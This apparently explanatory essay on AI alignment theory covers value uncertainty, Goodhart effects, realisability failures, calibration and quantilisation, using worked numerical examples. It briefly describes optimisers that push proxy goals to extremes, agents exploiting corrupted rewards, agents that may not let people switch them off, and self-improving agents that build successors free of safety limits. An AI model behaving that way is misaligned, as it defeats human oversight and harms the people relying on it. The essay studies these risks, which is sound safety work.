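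This is the worst case. Demski acknowledges that plausible goals will often overlap because they must all fit the same evidence about people. Suppose each of the other goals gives half its weight to what the true goal values and half to something else. The true goal's effective weight is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which guarantees it a value of at least 0.57. We don't know how much real goals would overlap in extreme outcomes, which are far from the evidence.

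In the comments on *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong replies that an agent will sacrifice the true goal completely only if value is roughly linear in resources. If value falls steeply when a key ingredient is lost, the agent has a strong reason to preserve that ingredient. The next table shows a test of this, using an agent that divides resources between the true goal (weight 0.4) and one other goal (weight 0.6).

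| How the agent values resources | Share of 10 units for the true goal | Share of 1,000 units for the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals linear | 0 | 0 |
| True goal logarithmic, other goal linear | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both goals logarithmic | 4 | 400 |

With a logarithm, every halving of resources does the same damage, so reducing them to nothing would be infinitely bad. Armstrong is right that this protects the true goal from a complete loss. But in the middle row, the true goal gets only 0.67 units no matter how many are available, because the other goal gains as much from its thousandth unit as from its first. Whether 0.67 units is enough depends on what people need. The agent also has to know that the losses are steep, and Armstrong lists this among the information designers must include.

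Multiplying the goals together, with their weights as exponents, gives the same result as the bottom row. Demski mentions this alternative in the comments and notes that it would never be worth reducing one goal to zero for the sake of others, but he expects it to have other problems. For example, a goal that nobody holds could also block an outcome if the agent had listed it.

### Asking, and what questions can't settle

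Another commenter on *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* objects that an agent uncertain between goals would ask which is right. When two goals with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 conflict completely, pursuing the likelier one is worth 0.6 on average. Knowing which was right would be worth 1, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 for an answer. Demski accepts that the agent would investigate at first, but argues that eventually the remaining questions would take more effort than the answers were worth or have no available answer. The agent would then optimise strongly for whatever mixture of goals was left.

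*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes one source of this leftover uncertainty. If an action is best under two goals, even a perfectly rational person who chooses it may not reveal which goal she has. Suppose an agent thinks a person is equally likely to want only tea or to like tea and coffee equally, and she chooses tea. Someone who liked both equally would choose tea half the time, so the agent's belief that she wants only tea rises to just 1/(1 + 0.5) = 67%, even if she is perfectly rational.

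Wei Dai, a commenter on Armstrong's proposal, raised the opposite concern, pointing out that nothing would hold the agent back if it resolved all its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong responds that some values are fuzzy, meaning that even complete knowledge would not make them precise. For example, someone who has never thought about population ethics might reach different conclusions depending on how others introduced the subject. Fuzziness could keep an agent from pursuing one narrow goal to the extreme, but it gives the agent no reason to treat a shout of "stop" as new evidence.

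### When the truth is not on the list

Bayesian guarantees often rely on realisability, the assumption that at least one of an agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose someone chooses tea or coffee each day, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that she picks tea 80% of the time or that she picks it 20% of the time. She actually picks it half the time. Each tea multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each coffee divides them by four. After 100 days, she may well have chosen one drink 55 times and the other 45. The agent will then favour one false hypothesis over the other by odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Which one it favours may later change, but it will spend most of its time almost certain of something false, with little reason to defer.

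Adding more hypotheses about the goal doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which total value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. An optimiser that cares only about x reduces y to zero and raises x to 4.25. A world that began with 3 of each falls in value from 6 to 4.25, but one that began with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Leaving out something valuable therefore doesn't always make the world worse than it was, but here it prevents the best outcome, which is worth about 6.6. A distribution over goals that all ignore beauty would lead to the same result as the single goal.

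Neth considers stopping the optimiser when things start to get worse. That requires people to notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause, and it requires the optimiser to let them switch it off.

Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realisability. He hopes to achieve it by defining human preferences as the result of a specified process for working them out from evidence, which guarantees that the right answer is in the set. The difficulty then lies in choosing the process. If the process misses something people care about, the agent can become certain of the process's result and still be wrong, as in the brain-scan example.

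Demski thinks calibration, which doesn't require a true hypothesis, is a better defence against ordinary overestimation. Suppose options with an estimated value above 0.99 have usually turned out to be worth 0.5. A calibrated agent would lower those estimates to 0.5 and might choose an option estimated at 0.989 instead. Shrinkage makes a similar correction but needs the right prior. Calibration needs a record of past outcomes, which an agent doesn't have for extreme options it has rarely or never tried. Strong optimisation tends to find these options.

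### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, limits how hard an agent optimises, so it doesn't need a correct list of goals. The designer starts with a distribution over actions that people already trust, such as what a competent employee might do. The agent ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines this precisely and treats ties at the cutoff the same way, so none has to be broken arbitrarily.

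The safety guarantee follows from the arithmetic. An action with probability p in the trusted distribution has a probability of at most p/q under quantilisation, because the agent divides by q the probability of every action it keeps. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the trusted distribution)/q.

This holds even if the estimates of value are completely wrong, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is probably fine, even though nobody has checked the apples.

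Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution is disastrous, and the estimated values are normally distributed. In the worst case, the disastrous actions have the highest estimates.

| Fraction kept | Average estimated value, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% |
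| 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% |

Once the fraction is down to 10%, each further tenfold cut adds less than one standard deviation to the average estimate but multiplies the possible risk by ten. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this can tempt designers to keep cutting, because performance seems to keep improving until the system fails, possibly without warning. The bound also applies to each decision separately, so an agent with a 1% chance of disaster per decision has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions.

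*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents that observe false rewards in some situations. Suppose an agent observes a reward of at least 0.8 in each of 100 situations, but the true reward in 5 of them is 0. An agent that divides its time equally among all 100 earns at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average. An agent that seeks only the highest observed reward might spend all its time in one of those 5 and earn nothing. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent can't stay in the high-reward situations for long.

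Quantilisation gives up the best actions along with the worst. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect the safety benefit to justify the drawbacks, because quantilisation restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be safe. Quantilisation also can't find good actions that the trusted distribution leaves out, so an agent that imitates employees and chooses from the top 1% of their actions will rarely do anything that no employee would have thought of.

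Designers also have to find a trustworthy distribution and estimate how much harm would result from sampling from it directly. If the disaster rate in the example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, keeping the top 1% would allow up to a 10% chance of disaster instead of 1%. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilising agent that improves itself or builds another agent has no particular reason to make the new agent quantilise too.
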